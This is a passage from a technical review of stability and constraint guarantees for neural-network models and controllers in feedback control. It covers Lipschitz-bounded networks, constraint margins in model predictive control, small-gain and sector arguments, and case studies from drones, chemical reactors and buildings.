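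The margin can depend heavily on the choice of distance. The two-neuron recurrent network that failed the simple spectral-norm test in an earlier section has a Lipschitz bound of 1.14 in the Euclidean norm, which gives a 20-step margin of about 0.9 for w = 0.01. In the weighted distance √(3·δx₁² + δx₂²), the same network contracts at a rate of 0.902. An error of 0.01 can be up to √3 × 0.01 ≈ 0.0173 in this distance, so the tube never grows beyond 0.0173/0.098 ≈ 0.18. The margin is then at most 0.18 on the second state and 0.10 on the first.

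Models that predict from a window of past values need such a weighting. At each step they copy most of the window unchanged, so, as Xu and colleagues point out, they can't contract in an unweighted norm. Consider

y(k+1) = 0.5·y(k−1) + u(k)

The state is the pair of the last two outputs. If we measure it by its larger component, L is 1 and the margin grows to 0.2 after 20 steps. If we multiply the older output by 0.71 before comparing, L is 0.71 and the margin stays below 0.035. For a large network, it is much harder to find good scaling factors and prove the resulting value of L.

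### A design for a δISS recurrent model

Recurrent networks add a difficulty because their hidden state cannot be measured. In *Reconciling Deep Learning and Control Theory*, Bonassi (2023) designed MPC schemes for δISS recurrent models. The schemes are stable when the model matches the plant, but Bonassi listed robustness to a mismatch as a remaining problem. Schimperna addresses this problem in *Data-driven Nonlinear Model Predictive Control* for gated recurrent units (GRUs) with limits on inputs and outputs.

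The design assumes that the plant behaves like

x⁺ = f(x, u), y = g(x) + e, with |e| ≤ ē

where f and g are the trained model. All of the model error appears in the output. This assumption is stronger than it looks, because e is the error of a simulation that never corrects itself, and ē has to limit that error for every input signal the controller might apply. A bound on one-step errors is not enough. Schimperna suggests estimating ē by the model's largest output error, but the largest error in a data set is only a lower bound on the true limit.

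The following numbers are invented. The model has one state, which is also its output, and contracts at a rate of 0.8. The output must stay below 1, the set point is 0.8, ē is 0.02 and the horizon is 10 steps.

The observer runs a copy of the model and corrects its state using the difference between the measured and predicted outputs. Suppose the estimation error is multiplied by 0.7 at each step, and an output error of 0.02 adds at most 0.002 per step. The estimation error then settles below 0.002/0.3 ≈ 0.0067. For a δISS model, the correction can be zero, because the effect of a wrong starting state fades by itself.

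The plan starts from the estimated state, so the margins that tighten its constraints must cover the output error, the estimation error and future corrections by the observer. In Schimperna's formulas, all three stay bounded because the model and the observer error both contract. In the example, the margin is 0.027 for the present output and 0.039 ten steps ahead, and it would never exceed 0.04. If the starting state is very uncertain, the margins begin wider and shrink as the estimate improves.

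**Terminal condition.** A δISS model approaches the matching steady state from any starting point when the input is held at its steady value, so the design needs no separate terminal controller. The plan must end within a distance α of the steady state, where α is the gap between the set point and the tightened limit. Here α = 1 − 0.8 − 0.039 = 0.161. This condition is unnecessary if there are no output constraints.

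**Recursive feasibility.** At the next step, the observer's correction moves the start of the plan by at most J. The shifted plan reuses the old inputs and adds the steady input at the end. Its final state is within 0.8·α + 0.8¹⁰·J of the steady state. This bound must be at most α, which requires 0.8¹⁰·J ≤ 0.2·α. With J = 0.0027, the left side is 0.0003 and the right side is 0.032, so the condition holds easily. A longer horizon makes the left side smaller, but it also widens the last margin and takes more computation.

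The steps so far keep the output near the set point but leave a steady offset, which an observer with a disturbance model can remove. Suppose the model's steady output is 2u and the plant's is 1.8u. For a target of 1, the controller applies u = 0.5 and the plant settles at 0.9. The observer treats the 0.1 shortfall as a constant disturbance, and the controller raises the model's target output to 1.1. The plant then settles at 0.99, and at 0.999 after another correction. In this simple version, the corrections converge if the plant's gain has the same sign as the model's and is less than twice as large.

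*Robust offset-free constrained Model Predictive Control with Long Short-Term Memory Networks* (2023) combines such an observer with tightened constraints and guarantees recursive feasibility when the reference changes slowly. Schimperna's simulations with an LSTM model include a case that violates the sufficient conditions for this guarantee but stays feasible. In another case, the optimization sometimes has no solution, and the controller temporarily drops several constraints.

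| Step | What it takes from the model's stability | What it assumes about the plant |
|---|---|---|
| Observer | A wrong starting state fades | The plant matches the model except for an output error of at most ē |
| Tightened constraints | The margins level off | ē holds for every input the controller may apply |
| Terminal condition | Holding the steady input is safe | The set point is further from the limits than the last margin |
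| Recursive feasibility | Corrections hardly affect the end of the plan | The initial estimation error has a known limit |
| Offset removal | Each constant input leads to one steady state | The disturbance settles, and the plant can reach the target |

Setting the observer's correction to zero shows how much the guarantee depends on the assumption about the plant. Once the initial error has faded, the margin is 0.02 at every step, which is smaller than with the correction. But the controller then uses no measurements and steers the plant by simulation alone. The proof still holds because it assumes that the simulation error never exceeds ē. If a pump wears out and the error exceeds ē, the controller cannot detect it.

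### Closed-loop experiments with stable and Lipschitz-bounded models

Schimperna tested a contracting REN on a simulated pH process, in which a tank mixes an acid, a buffer and a base. The controller adjusts the flow of the base between 12.5 and 17 millilitres per second. The process is a demanding test because its gain varies by several orders of magnitude over a modest pH range. The REN had five states and eight neurons, and the data were 20,000 samples taken 10 seconds apart. On test data the model reached a fit of 86.8%, where 100% would be perfect. With a horizon of 10 steps, the MPC followed a series of pH targets and respected the input limits, but model error left a small steady offset. The test had no output constraints, so it did not evaluate constraint margins.

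Xie, Bonassi and Scattolini (2024), in *Learning Control Affine Neural NARX Models for Internal Model Control design*, worked with a laboratory rig of four water tanks. They trained autoregressive models whose next output depends linearly on the current input, which makes the models easy to invert. Their controller uses this inverse to choose the input and feeds back the difference between the measured and predicted output. They found that training the model to be δISS made the closed loop more reliable under measurement noise and model error. In simulation, the controller tracked about as well as MPC with a small fraction of the computation.

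Tan and Wu study noise in the training data, using a simulated reactor that converts one chemical into another and releases heat. The desired operating point, at 402 kelvin, is unstable, so the controller must keep adjusting the feed concentration and the heating. They use a function V that measures the distance from the operating point, and a backup controller that stabilizes the reactor from any state with V ≤ 372. At each step, the MPC must choose an input that makes the predicted V no larger than it would be under the backup controller. Once V is below 2, the predicted V must stay below 2. The horizon is only two steps of 3.6 seconds each.

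Tan and Wu started the reactor 72 kelvin hotter and 1.65 kilomoles per cubic metre more dilute than its operating point, where V is about 354. Using the Lipschitz-bounded network trained on clean data, the controller steered the reactor almost exactly as it did with the true equations. They repeated the test with the two noise-trained networks described earlier. With the bounded network, the control inputs stayed close to those computed from the true equations. With the ordinary network, the inputs swung widely, V stayed much higher, and the reactor did not settle properly at the operating point.

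This is good evidence that a Lipschitz bound can stop a large network from fitting noise and disrupting the controller, but the published comparison covers only one starting state and one noise level, with the same oversized ordinary network as before. The controller also uses the predictions without any margin for model error. A rough calculation in the networks' scaled units gives a two-step tube of (1 + 1.1)·w = 2.1w for the bounded network and (1 + 245)·w = 246w for the ordinary one. Over 20 steps, even the bounded network's tube would grow to about 70w, because its bound is still above 1.

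Wang, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Input Convex Lipschitz Recurrent Neural Networks for Robust and Efficient Process Modeling*, also wanted to make the optimization easier. The outputs of a recurrent network with nonnegative weights and ReLU activations are convex functions of its inputs. With a suitable objective, the MPC problem is then convex, so every local minimum is a global one. They also rescale each weight matrix to a spectral norm just below 1.

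They applied the network to a similar reactor and to a system that turns waste heat into mechanical power. The waste-heat model has seven states, and the MPC adjusts the speeds of a pump and an expander to control the pressure and the superheat (how far the vapour is above its boiling point). Both studies used simulations. The average times to solve the MPC problem once were:

| Model | Reactor | Waste heat |
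|---|---|---|
| Ordinary recurrent network | 152 s | 174 s |
| LSTM | 149 s | 170 s |
| Lipschitz recurrent network | 141 s | 164 s |
| Input-convex network | 82 s | 133 s |
| Input-convex Lipschitz network | 101 s | 138 s |

Convexity saves time, but all of these times are far too long for a controller like Tan and Wu's, which acts every 3.6 seconds. The Lipschitz constraint makes the convex network slightly slower to optimize but much easier to train. With 512 neurons per layer, training succeeded only with the constraint. Both networks, like the Lipschitz recurrent network, also tolerated noisy training data much better than the ordinary ones.

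Wang and colleagues state that their network has a Lipschitz constant of at most 1, but their proof is wrong. The proof bounds the combined effect of the new input and the previous state by the larger of the two weight norms, although the effects can add up. With one neuron and both weights at 0.999, raising a constant positive input by 1 raises the output by about 5 after five steps and by 999 in the long run. Their measured constants are below 1, but they come from random pairs of inputs and are only lower bounds. A tube based on the claimed constant could therefore be much too narrow.

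### Margins from recorded errors

Xu and colleagues avoid Lipschitz constants. They control the heating of a simulated building in Spain that has four apartments and eight temperature zones. Every zone has to stay between 19 and 24 °C while the controller shifts electricity use to cheaper hours. Their model is a transformer, which predicts the temperatures 15 minutes ahead by weighing all the values in a window of past data against each other. They considered a useful Lipschitz bound or contraction rate too hard to obtain for such a model.

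Instead, they run the model over recorded data and note its largest temperature error after one step, two steps and so on. Conformal prediction then turns these errors into margins. For 99% coverage and 999 recorded runs, the margin for a given step is the 990th smallest error at that step. If the next run is statistically interchangeable with the recorded ones, its error is equally likely to take any place in the ranking, so it has at least a 99% chance of staying within the margin. This coverage requires at least 99 runs, because with fewer the margin is infinite.

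Xu and colleagues tested three controllers over a cold January week, with a horizon of one hour. One was an ordinary MPC, and the other two were policies, which are networks trained on the model to compute the thermostat setpoints directly. One policy was trained on a finished model and the other together with its model. Xu and colleagues chose settings to push the policies towards the temperature limits. They measured violations in degree-hours, so one zone that is 2 degrees too cold for 3 hours counts as 6.

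| Controller | Violation without margins | Violation with margins | Bill without margins | Bill with margins |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MPC | 15.3 | 0.09 | €223 | €229 |
| Policy, model trained first | 55.4 | 0 | €197 | €247 |
| Policy, trained with its model | 277.1 | 0 | €200 | €249 |

The margins almost eliminated the violations but raised the bill by about 25% under the policies. Under the MPC, the bill rose by only 3%, but the MPC was allowed to relax the tightened limits when necessary. Its average computing time rose from 2.4 to 12.1 seconds per step, while the policies needed less than a millisecond.

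The margins for the MPC's model were 1.12, 1.63, 2.04 and 2.35 °C. The permitted range is only 5 °C wide, so applying the last margin at both ends leaves a band of 0.3 °C for the predicted temperatures. Longer horizons often leave no room. For policies trained together with their models, 76 of 80 configurations had some room at every step of a one-hour horizon, but only 4 of 80 did for two hours. Training the model first avoided this problem in all 16 configurations, because that training puts more weight on accuracy over several steps.

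### Weighing the two kinds of margin

A Lipschitz tube would have failed on this building. If we take the one-step margin of 1.12 °C as w and set L to 1, the lowest value for this type of model in an unweighted norm, the margins for the first three steps are 1.12, 2.25 and 3.37 °C, and no temperature satisfies the constraints once they are tightened by the third. A contraction tube would need a rate below 0.55 per quarter of an hour to leave any allowed temperatures over a long horizon, which is fast for a building that can hold its heat for hours. The recorded errors grew more slowly than the worst case because real errors partly cancel, and conformal prediction can use this to give smaller margins without a model of the cancellation.

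This approach gives a weaker guarantee. Xu and colleagues certify only the next step, by combining the 99% coverage with a separate test of how often the controller's predictions respect the tightened limits. For policies trained together with their models, the median certified probability of keeping every zone and thermostat within its limits was 81.4%. At 96 steps a day, that would permit violations in an average of 18 steps. For policies trained on a finished model, the median was zero, but one such policy had no violations during the test week, so the certificate can be very pessimistic.

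The margins can also be too optimistic. They come from recorded thermostat settings, so the 99% no longer applies if the finished controller more often uses settings for which the model is less accurate. The margins also don't ensure recursive feasibility. They grow by 0.51 °C from the first step to the second, so the shifted-plan argument would work only if the model contracted at a rate of 0.45 or less.

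A contraction tube has neither of these weaknesses, provided that w and ρ are correct for the whole operating region. For a δISS model, ρ comes from the weights and is as reliable as the proof. But w is usually a limit estimated from a finite sample, as in Schimperna's design, so it remains uncertain even when a deterministic proof uses it. The advantage of the tube is that only w needs empirical justification, and the rest of the prediction follows from it.

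This suggests using statistics to choose w, the bound on the one-step error, and contraction to bound how these errors accumulate over the horizon. If each one-step error exceeds w with a probability of at most 1%, all 20 errors in a horizon stay within w with a probability of at least 80%, even if they depend on each other. Raising this to 99% requires a probability of at most 0.05% per step, which takes at least 1,999 independent test runs instead of 99. That is far less work than covering a region with many dimensions, but the test runs have to include the inputs that the finished controller will choose.

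## Proving that the feedback loop is stable

Constraint margins protect a plan that MPC recomputes at every step. Many other controllers compute each input directly from the current state, without a plan. If such a controller contains a network, the network's output changes the plant's state, which becomes the network's next input. To prove that signals in this loop can't grow without bound, engineers split it into two blocks. One is a system they know well, and the other is the network or its error, for which they may know only a bound.

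### The small-gain theorem

Let the known block turn a signal e₁ into y₁, and let the learned block turn e₂ into y₂. Each block receives the other's output plus an outside disturbance:

e₁ = d₁ + y₂, e₂ = d₂ + y₁

Suppose that both blocks start at rest and have gains γ₁ and γ₂ in the same signal norm. Then

‖e₁‖ ≤ ‖d₁‖ + γ₂·‖e₂‖ ≤ ‖d₁‖ + γ₂·‖d₂‖ + γ₁γ₂·‖e₁‖

If γ₁γ₂ is below 1, we can move the last term to the left and divide:

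‖e₁‖ ≤ (‖d₁‖ + γ₂·‖d₂‖) / (1 − γ₁γ₂)

The same steps bound e₂, so bounded disturbances produce bounded signals everywhere in the loop. But we can subtract γ₁γ₂·‖e₁‖ from both sides only if ‖e₁‖ is finite, which is what we are trying to prove. In the full proof, we therefore measure each signal over the first T steps, where it is finite. The resulting bound doesn't depend on T, so it holds for all time.

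To prove the incremental form, we compare two runs of the loop with different disturbances. We replace every signal in the proof with the difference between the two runs, and every gain with the incremental gain. The algebra is the same, so a small change in the disturbances causes a proportionately small change in every signal.

The theorem assumes that the loop equations have a solution. Teel and colleagues give a simple case where there usually isn't one. If both blocks pass their input through unchanged, then e₁ = d₁ + d₂ + e₁, which is impossible unless d₁ + d₂ = 0. A delay of one time step anywhere in the loop prevents this problem.

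Teel and colleagues also extend the theorem to blocks without a finite gain. In one of their examples, a linear system drives a second system whose response to an input of size r grows like ε·(eʳ − 1), which no constant gain can bound. But the linear system receives its input through a saturation, so its undisturbed output can't exceed some number g, and the loop is stable if ε < 1/(eᵍ − 1). For g = 2, this condition is approximately ε < 0.157.

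### A loop with one state

Consider

x⁺ = 0.3x + φ(x) + d

where φ is a network with φ(0) = 0 and Lipschitz constant L. The known block is x⁺ = 0.3x + e. Its impulse response 1, 0.3, 0.09, … adds up to 1/0.7 ≈ 1.43, which is its gain in the peak norm and also in the energy norm. The gain of φ is at most L, so the small-gain condition is L/0.7 < 1. Any φ with a Lipschitz constant below 0.7 is safe.

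With L = 0.5 and a disturbance of at most 0.1, a state that starts at zero never exceeds 0.1/(0.7 − 0.5) = 0.5. Two disturbances that never differ by more than 0.01 produce states that never differ by more than 0.05. The condition φ(0) = 0 puts the resting point at 0. With φ(x) = 0.5x + 0.2, the effect of the starting state still dies out, but the loop settles at 1 instead.

The limit of 0.7 is the best possible without more information about φ, because φ(x) = 0.7x turns the loop into x⁺ = x + d, which adds up its disturbances forever. But the theorem also does not cover φ(x) = −0.9x, for which the product of the gains is 1.29, even though the resulting loop, x⁺ = −0.6x + d, is stable. A gain measures only size, so the theorem's condition is the same whether φ pushes the state toward zero or away from it.

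### Using the sign as well as the size

A sector bound keeps the sign. It states that φ(x) always lies between α·x and β·x. To use it, move part of φ into the known block. Write φ(x) = −0.3x + ψ(x), and the loop becomes

x⁺ = ψ(x) + d

The known block is now a pure delay with a gain of 1, so the loop is stable if |ψ(x)| is at most r·|x| for some r below 1. The original φ can therefore lie in any sector strictly inside −1.3 to 0.7. For example, φ(x) = −0.9x gives ψ(x) = −0.6x, which meets the condition with r = 0.6.

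The same shift can also work when the known block is unstable and therefore has no finite gain. In x⁺ = 1.2x + φ(x), the state shrinks at every step if φ(x) lies between −2x and −0.4x.

For linear systems with more states, the circle theorem gives a graphical test of stability. It turns the sector into a disc in the complex plane, and the engineer checks how the system's frequency response (its Nyquist plot) passes around the disc. Teel and colleagues apply it to an unstable system with the transfer function 175/((s − 1)(s + 4)²). A disc centred at −8.1 with radius 2.2 fits inside the loop of the plot, which proves stability for every nonlinearity whose output lies between −0.169 and −0.098 times its input. Their chapter misprints the sector as −0.372 to −0.214, but the disc for that sector is centred near −3.7 and crosses the plot.

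The continuous-time system dx/dt = −x − φ(x) is stable for every φ that has the same sign as x, however steep φ is, because the φ term always pushes the state toward zero. This guarantee no longer holds when the system is sampled, because a steep φ can then push the state past zero and leave it farther from zero on the other side.

A sector bound gives stability about zero, but not a finite incremental gain. For example, the loop x⁺ = 0.9x·sin(10x) shrinks the state by at least 10% per step, yet near x = 0.94 it multiplies a small difference between two states by about 8.5. For the incremental result, α and β must bound the slope of φ between any two points.

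### Quadratic constraints and their cost

The shift was easy to guess for one state and one function. An integral quadratic constraint (IQC) lets a computer search for the proof instead. It describes a block by a quadratic inequality between its input and output, which need only hold when summed over time. With w = φ(x), a sector from −1.2 to 0.6 becomes

(w + 1.2x) · (0.6x − w) ≥ 0

This particular inequality holds at every step, so the sum holds too. To prove stability, look for a measure of the state's size that falls whenever the inequality holds. Here x² works:

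(0.3x + w)² − x² + (w + 1.2x)·(0.6x − w) = −0.19x²

The last term on the left is never negative, so the next state's square is at most 0.81x², and the state shrinks by at least 10% per step.

In general, the size measure is xᵀPx, each constraint gets a nonnegative multiplier, and P and the multipliers are found by solving an LMI. A network contributes one constraint per neuron, as in LipSDP. These constraints keep information that a Lipschitz bound for the whole network discards. For example, the network φ(x) = −1.2·tanh(x) has a Lipschitz constant of 1.2, above the limit of 0.7, but the loop still contracts because the network's slope is always between −1.2 and 0. The LMI that makes a REN contracting is the same kind of test, applied to a model instead of a control loop.

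The drawback of this test is the amount of computation it takes. For a plant with 12 states and a controller with 400 neurons, P has 78 unknown entries, there are 400 multipliers, and the basic matrix has 412 rows. That is manageable, but solving time grows quickly with the number of neurons, as it does for LipSDP, and the test has to run again whenever someone retrains the network. Constraints that link different time steps can prove more, but they need filters, whose states enlarge the matrix. The small-gain test needs only two numbers, so it is usually the first to try.

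### Neural Lander

The landing controller of Shi and colleagues contains a loop with no delay, in which the motor speeds and the network's output depend on each other. The network's estimate of the air force depends on the motor speeds because faster rotors push more air against the ground. The controller subtracts that estimate from the desired force and computes the motor speeds that produce the remainder.

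The controller breaks this circle by giving the network the motor speeds from the previous step. In simplified form, the calculation is

u_new = B⁻¹ · (desired thrust and torques − network's force estimate at u_old)

where u contains the squared motor speeds, and the matrix B converts them into thrust and torques. Two different values of u_old lead to results that differ by at most ‖B⁻¹‖·L times as much, where L is the network's Lipschitz constant. If

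‖B⁻¹‖ · L < 1

and the drone's state stays fixed, repeating the calculation converges to the one correct answer. With a product of 0.5, each repetition at least halves the remaining error. With a product of 1.2, the motor commands could swing further from the answer each time. This is the incremental small-gain condition for the circle, and spectral normalization lets the designer set L to meet it.

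Using old motor speeds also adds an error to the force estimate, which the earlier 5 cm calculation left aside. Shi and colleagues assume that the motor command changes by at most ρ·‖s‖ from one step to the next, where s is the combined velocity and height error. The estimate is then off by at most a further L·ρ·‖s‖, which works against the feedback gain K. The height error settles within

ε / (Λ · (K − L·ρ))

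where ε is the largest error in the network's force prediction. With the earlier numbers (ε = 0.5, K = 5, Λ = 2) and L·ρ = 1, the guarantee loosens from 5 cm to 6.25 cm. If L·ρ reaches K, there is no guarantee.

The assumption about ρ is questionable because it requires the motor command to stay constant when s is zero, but a drone that follows a curved path perfectly still has to change its motor speeds. Shi and colleagues' argument for the assumption instead supports a fixed limit c on the change in the command per step. With that limit, the bound becomes (ε + L·c)/(Λ·K), so the drone still settles near its path, at a slightly different distance.

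The network had four hidden layers, 12 inputs and 3 outputs, and ran on a 1.47 kg drone. Cameras around the room measured the drone's position 100 times a second. The baseline was the same controller with the network's output set to zero. In the first test, the drone rose to 1 metre and landed again, ten times with each controller. The network removed the 13 cm landing error and reduced sideways drift by up to 90%.

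In the second test, the drone flew an ellipse that passed close above a table and out over its edge once every 10 seconds. The ground effect disappears abruptly at the edge. Shi and colleagues trained a new network for this task, with the horizontal position as an extra input. This network reduced the height error from 15.3 cm to 2.7 cm.

Of the simpler models, a linear one reduced the height error but couldn't land the drone, and a constant correction caused large errors at take-off. Networks trained without spectral normalization sometimes produced commands that crashed the drone. The training data covered vertical speeds of up to 1 metre per second, and at faster descents the normalized network's predictions stayed much smoother than the unnormalized network's.

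These crashes are good evidence that limiting the network's slope helps. They are weaker evidence for the theorem, because Shi and colleagues report neither L nor ‖B⁻¹‖, so a reader can't check whether the drone met the condition. The limit ε also remains an assumption, since 350 seconds of data can't cover a region with 12 inputs densely enough to prove that it holds.

### A network that keeps learning in flight

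A Lipschitz bound is even more useful when the weights change during operation, because any check of the network is out of date after the next update. In *Bridging the Model-Reality Gap with Lipschitz Network Adaptation* (2021), Zhou, Pereida and colleagues from Schoellig's group trained a network during flight to make a drone respond like a simple reference model. The network takes the drone's state, the reference model's state and the command u as input, and adds a correction to the command. It uses the orthonormal weights and sorted activations of Anil and colleagues, scaled by L, so its Lipschitz constant stays at or below L after every update.

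The proof is the small-gain argument again. Suppose the energy norm of the drone's state x is at most γ times that of its total input, plus a constant β for the starting state. Without biases, the network outputs zero for zero input, so its correction is at most L times the size of what it reads. Substituting one bound into the other gives

‖x‖ ≤ (γ·(1 + L)·‖u‖ + γ·L·‖x_ref‖ + β) / (1 − γ·L)

where x_ref is the reference model's state. The corrected drone is stable if L < 1/γ, whatever the network learns and however fast it learns it. In simulation, a conventional tanh network had one best learning rate and could destabilize the system at higher ones. The Lipschitz network remained stable at every rate tested.

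Zhou and colleagues estimated γ as 0.68 for the real drone, an off-the-shelf Parrot Bebop, from its responses to a set of sine waves. They set L to 0.8, well below the limit of 1.47. The estimate is only a lower bound on γ, but the condition still holds if the true value is up to 1.25, or 84% above the estimate. In the simulation they left almost no margin, with γ = 1.12 and L = 0.89. The theorem still applies there, but it guarantees only that the state is less than about 660 times the command.

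The drone had to balance an upright pendulum on top of itself, which it couldn't do without the network. With the network, it hovered with a root-mean-square error of 8 cm in its own position and 2 cm in the pendulum's. It also kept the pendulum upright while flying a circle with a radius of 25 cm, with errors of 27 cm and 4 cm. The loop was stable, but the drone tracked the circle poorly. It would have had a smaller error, 25 cm, if it had stayed at the centre.

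The theorem also does not cover the whole experiment. In the theorem, the command is an external signal, but in the experiment a second controller computed it from the positions of the drone and the pendulum. This outer loop relies on the corrected drone behaving like the reference model, and Zhou and colleagues left the effect of any remaining difference between the two to future work.

### Stable networks inside the controller

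So far, limiting the network's gain has kept the loop stable. A different arrangement needs no such limit if the plant is already stable and the model is exact.

In internal model control, the controller runs a copy of the model alongside the plant. At each step it subtracts the model's prediction from the measured state. If the model is exact, the difference is the disturbance w that has just hit the plant. A network M then computes the input from the history of w alone. Because M's output cannot affect w, no feedback loop remains that could become unstable, and the system is stable for any stable M, whatever its weights.

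For the plant x⁺ = 0.8x + u + w, ordinary feedback u = −k·x is stable only for k between −0.2 and 1.8. With internal model control, the designer could choose u = −5w. This is bad control because a disturbance of 1 produces an input of −5, but the state still decays by 20% per step afterwards.

*Learning to Boost the Performance of Stable Nonlinear Systems* (Furieri, Galimberti and Ferrari-Trecate, 2024) proves this for nonlinear plants. It also proves the converse, that every controller that keeps the stable plant stable has this form for some stable M, so the arrangement excludes no useful controller. The paper calls the approach performance boosting because the plant is already stable and the network only improves its behavior. An unstable plant first needs a simple stabilizing controller.

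If M is a REN, training can use any objective and stop at any time. Furieri and colleagues simulated two vehicles that had to pass between obstacles without colliding. When they stopped training at 25%, 50% or 75%, the vehicles still reached their targets, but along worse paths.

### What model error does to the guarantee

If the model is wrong, the computed difference contains the model error as well as the disturbance. The error depends on the state and the input, so the loop is back. Furieri and colleagues show that it remains stable if

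gain of M < 1 / (gain of the model error × (gain of the plant + 1))

Suppose the plant above is really x⁺ = 0.9x + u + w, while the model still uses 0.8. The model error is 0.1x, with a gain of 0.1, and the plant's gain is 10. The condition then allows M a gain of up to 1/(0.1 × 11) ≈ 0.91. If M multiplies by a constant, the loop is stable for constants between −10 and 1. The condition is therefore nearly exact for positive constants and very cautious for negative ones, because, like every small-gain condition, it ignores the sign.

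As the model improves, the limit on M rises to infinity. The ordinary small-gain theorem is stricter because it would limit the whole controller's gain to the inverse of the plant's gain even if the model were perfect.

Using the condition requires a bound on the gain of the model error, which Furieri and colleagues call cumbersome to compute for general nonlinear systems. They tested vehicles with masses 10% above and below the model's, and the vehicles stayed stable, but nobody checked whether the condition held in these tests. They point out that the designer can always reduce the gain of M until the condition holds, but without a bound on the error, the designer doesn't know how small the gain must be.

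### When the controller can't measure the full state

Internal model control in this form requires the whole state, whereas the Youla parameterization, a classical result for linear systems, requires only the measured outputs. It starts from a base controller that stabilizes the plant using an observer's estimate of the state. A stable system Q then receives the difference between the measured and predicted outputs and adds its output to the plant's input.

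*Learning Over Contracting and Lipschitz Closed-Loops for Partially-Observed Nonlinear Systems (Extended Version)* (Barbara, Wang and Manchester, 2023) extends this to nonlinear plants, with a REN as Q. If the base loop and the observer are contracting and have finite incremental gains, then the whole loop is also contracting and has a finite incremental gain for every such Q. The proof requires the observer to reproduce the plant exactly. The observer's error then fades to zero whatever Q does, so Q's input eventually stops depending on Q's own actions.

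This argument fails under an unknown disturbance, as the paper's own example shows. The plant is x⁺ = 0.5·sin(x) + u + d, the observer copies it without d, and Q multiplies the difference between the two by 10. With d = 0, the effect of the starting state dies out. With d held at 1, the loop can settle into different solutions, depending on where it started. The constant disturbance therefore destroys contraction here, although the state stays bounded in both cases.

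Barbara and colleagues trained the design on two simulated tasks, levitating a ball with a magnet and swinging up a pendulum on a rotating arm. The best policies matched a nonlinear MPC. An LSTM without any guarantee did slightly worse on the first task and slightly better on the second. Tighter Lipschitz bounds on Q worsened performance in normal operation but generally made the loop more robust to deliberately chosen measurement errors. This stopped working when the bound was too tight, and on the pendulum a bound of 25 gave less robust policies than a looser one.

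However, the pendulum results don't test the theorem. The theorem assumes Lipschitz continuous functions, but the base controller switches control laws at 30 degrees from vertical, which normally makes the input jump. Both tasks also included random noise that the observer had no access to.

### Adding hard limits

A stable loop can still violate constraints. Furieri and colleagues wanted their vehicles to overshoot the target height by no more than 0.1. After ordinary training, the vehicles violated this limit 67% of the time. Adding a penalty to the objective reduced this to 5%. Guaranteeing such limits for every M remained an open problem.

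Ravasio, Saccani and colleagues (2025), in *Learning stabilising policies for constrained nonlinear systems*, design a stabilising controller for plants described by a class of recurrent networks. The plant's input is the sum of a linear feedback and an extra input from a REN in an internal model control arrangement. The linear feedback, designed with LMIs, keeps the state inside an ellipsoid where all input and output limits hold, for every disturbance within a known limit and every extra input within a chosen range. The controller clips the REN's output to that range. A wider range gives the REN more room to improve performance, but it shrinks the ellipsoid from which the plant can safely start.

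The clipping also makes the constraints less sensitive to model error. The state stays in the ellipsoid whatever the REN computes, as long as the disturbance stays within its assumed limit. This holds even if the disturbance depends on the state, as model error does. The proof that the state converges is more fragile, because it relies on the disturbance being an external signal that doesn't depend on the state.

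They tested the method on a simulated pH process like Schimperna's, using a ten-state model, the same limits on the base flow and a permitted pH range of 5.94 to 9.13. Acid discharge does more environmental damage than alkaline discharge, so their objective penalized the concentration of hydrogen ions instead of the pH error. Over 20 runs, this reduced acid deviations by an average of 7.9% compared with training the same controller on the ordinary tracking error. The gain is modest, but an MPC designer would normally replace such an objective with a quadratic one to keep the optimization tractable. The method assumes that the controller can measure the recurrent model's state. In practice, an observer would have to estimate that state, and the LMIs would have to allow for the observer's error.

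### Lyapunov functions from Lipschitz networks

A Lyapunov function V measures how far the whole closed loop is from its target. If V falls along every trajectory, the loop is stable, and no product of gains has to be below 1. Take the plant dx/dt = x + u + d, with |d| at most 0.1 and the controller u = −3x. With V = x²/2,

dV/dt = −2x² + x·d ≤ −2x² + 0.1·|x|

which is negative whenever |x| is above 0.05. The state therefore ends up within 0.05 of zero, or arbitrarily close to that range, for every allowed disturbance.

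For complicated plants, nobody knows a suitable V in advance. *Learning Robust Control Lyapunov Functions through Lipschitz Neural Networks* trains two Lipschitz-bounded networks together, one for V and one for the controller. The user supplies a limit on the disturbance at each state, such as a bound on the model error. Training penalizes sampled states where V is not positive or could rise under the worst allowed disturbance. The conditions could still fail between samples, so a branch-and-bound algorithm then divides the region into boxes and tries to prove the conditions on each one.

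The Lipschitz bounds make this second step faster. Together with smooth activations, they limit the second and third derivatives of V, so the algorithm can use larger boxes. Suppose a condition holds at the centre of a box with a margin of 0.01, and all the relevant derivative limits are 1. With a limit on the slope alone, the proof covers points within 0.01 of the centre. If the slope at the centre is known to be zero and the second derivative is limited, it covers points within 0.14. In four dimensions, the larger radius reduces the number of boxes by a factor of about 40,000.

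Restricting the slope of V loses no generality on a bounded region, because any valid V remains valid when multiplied by a small positive number. The controller can't be rescaled this way, so it may need a larger Lipschitz bound. The paper tests the method on six simulated systems, including a cart with a pole, a planar drone and a robot arm. The number of boxes can still grow exponentially with the number of states.

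## Checking a claimed guarantee on the deployed system

Suppose an assessor receives a controller whose documentation gives a "Lipschitz bound of 1". The controller is a network that reads 16 temperatures in a heated process and sets a valve between 0% and 100% open. (All the numbers for this valve are invented.) The assessor first needs to know which function and operating region the bound covers, and whether it is a proved upper limit or only the steepest slope that a search found. The remaining checks, in order, are:

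| Check | Error it catches | How the error shows |
|---|---|---|
| Convert the bound to physical units | The bound applies only to normalized signals | Two inputs in physical units give a ratio above the bound |
| Match the norms | A Euclidean bound with a separate error limit for each sensor | Small errors on all sensors together move the output too far |
| Recompute the matrix norms from the deployed weights | Power iteration that stopped early, or a faulty export | The product of the norms exceeds the bound |
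| Recheck the certificate's matrix | A solver result that is only approximately valid | An eigenvalue has the wrong sign |
| Compare the deployed program with the original network | Rounding and quantization | The same input gives different outputs |
| Measure the timing | A longer sampling period or delay than the proof assumes | Oscillations that grow or fade too slowly |

### Units and data scaling

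Training software usually subtracts each signal's mean and divides by its standard deviation. If L is the Lipschitz bound for the normalized signals, the bound in physical units is L·s_out/s_in, where s_in and s_out are the standard deviations of the input and output. With s_in = 5 °C and s_out = 20 percentage points of valve opening, a bound of 1 becomes 4 percentage points per °C.

Converting the bound can change whether the loop passes the small-gain test. If the process has a gain of 0.3 °C per point, the product of the gains is 1.2 with the converted bound, and the loop fails. An assessor who used the unconverted bound of 1 would get 0.3 and pass the loop.

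When the inputs have different standard deviations s₁, s₂, …, changes of δ₁, δ₂, … in the temperatures move the valve by at most

L · s_out · √((δ₁/s₁)² + (δ₂/s₂)² + …)

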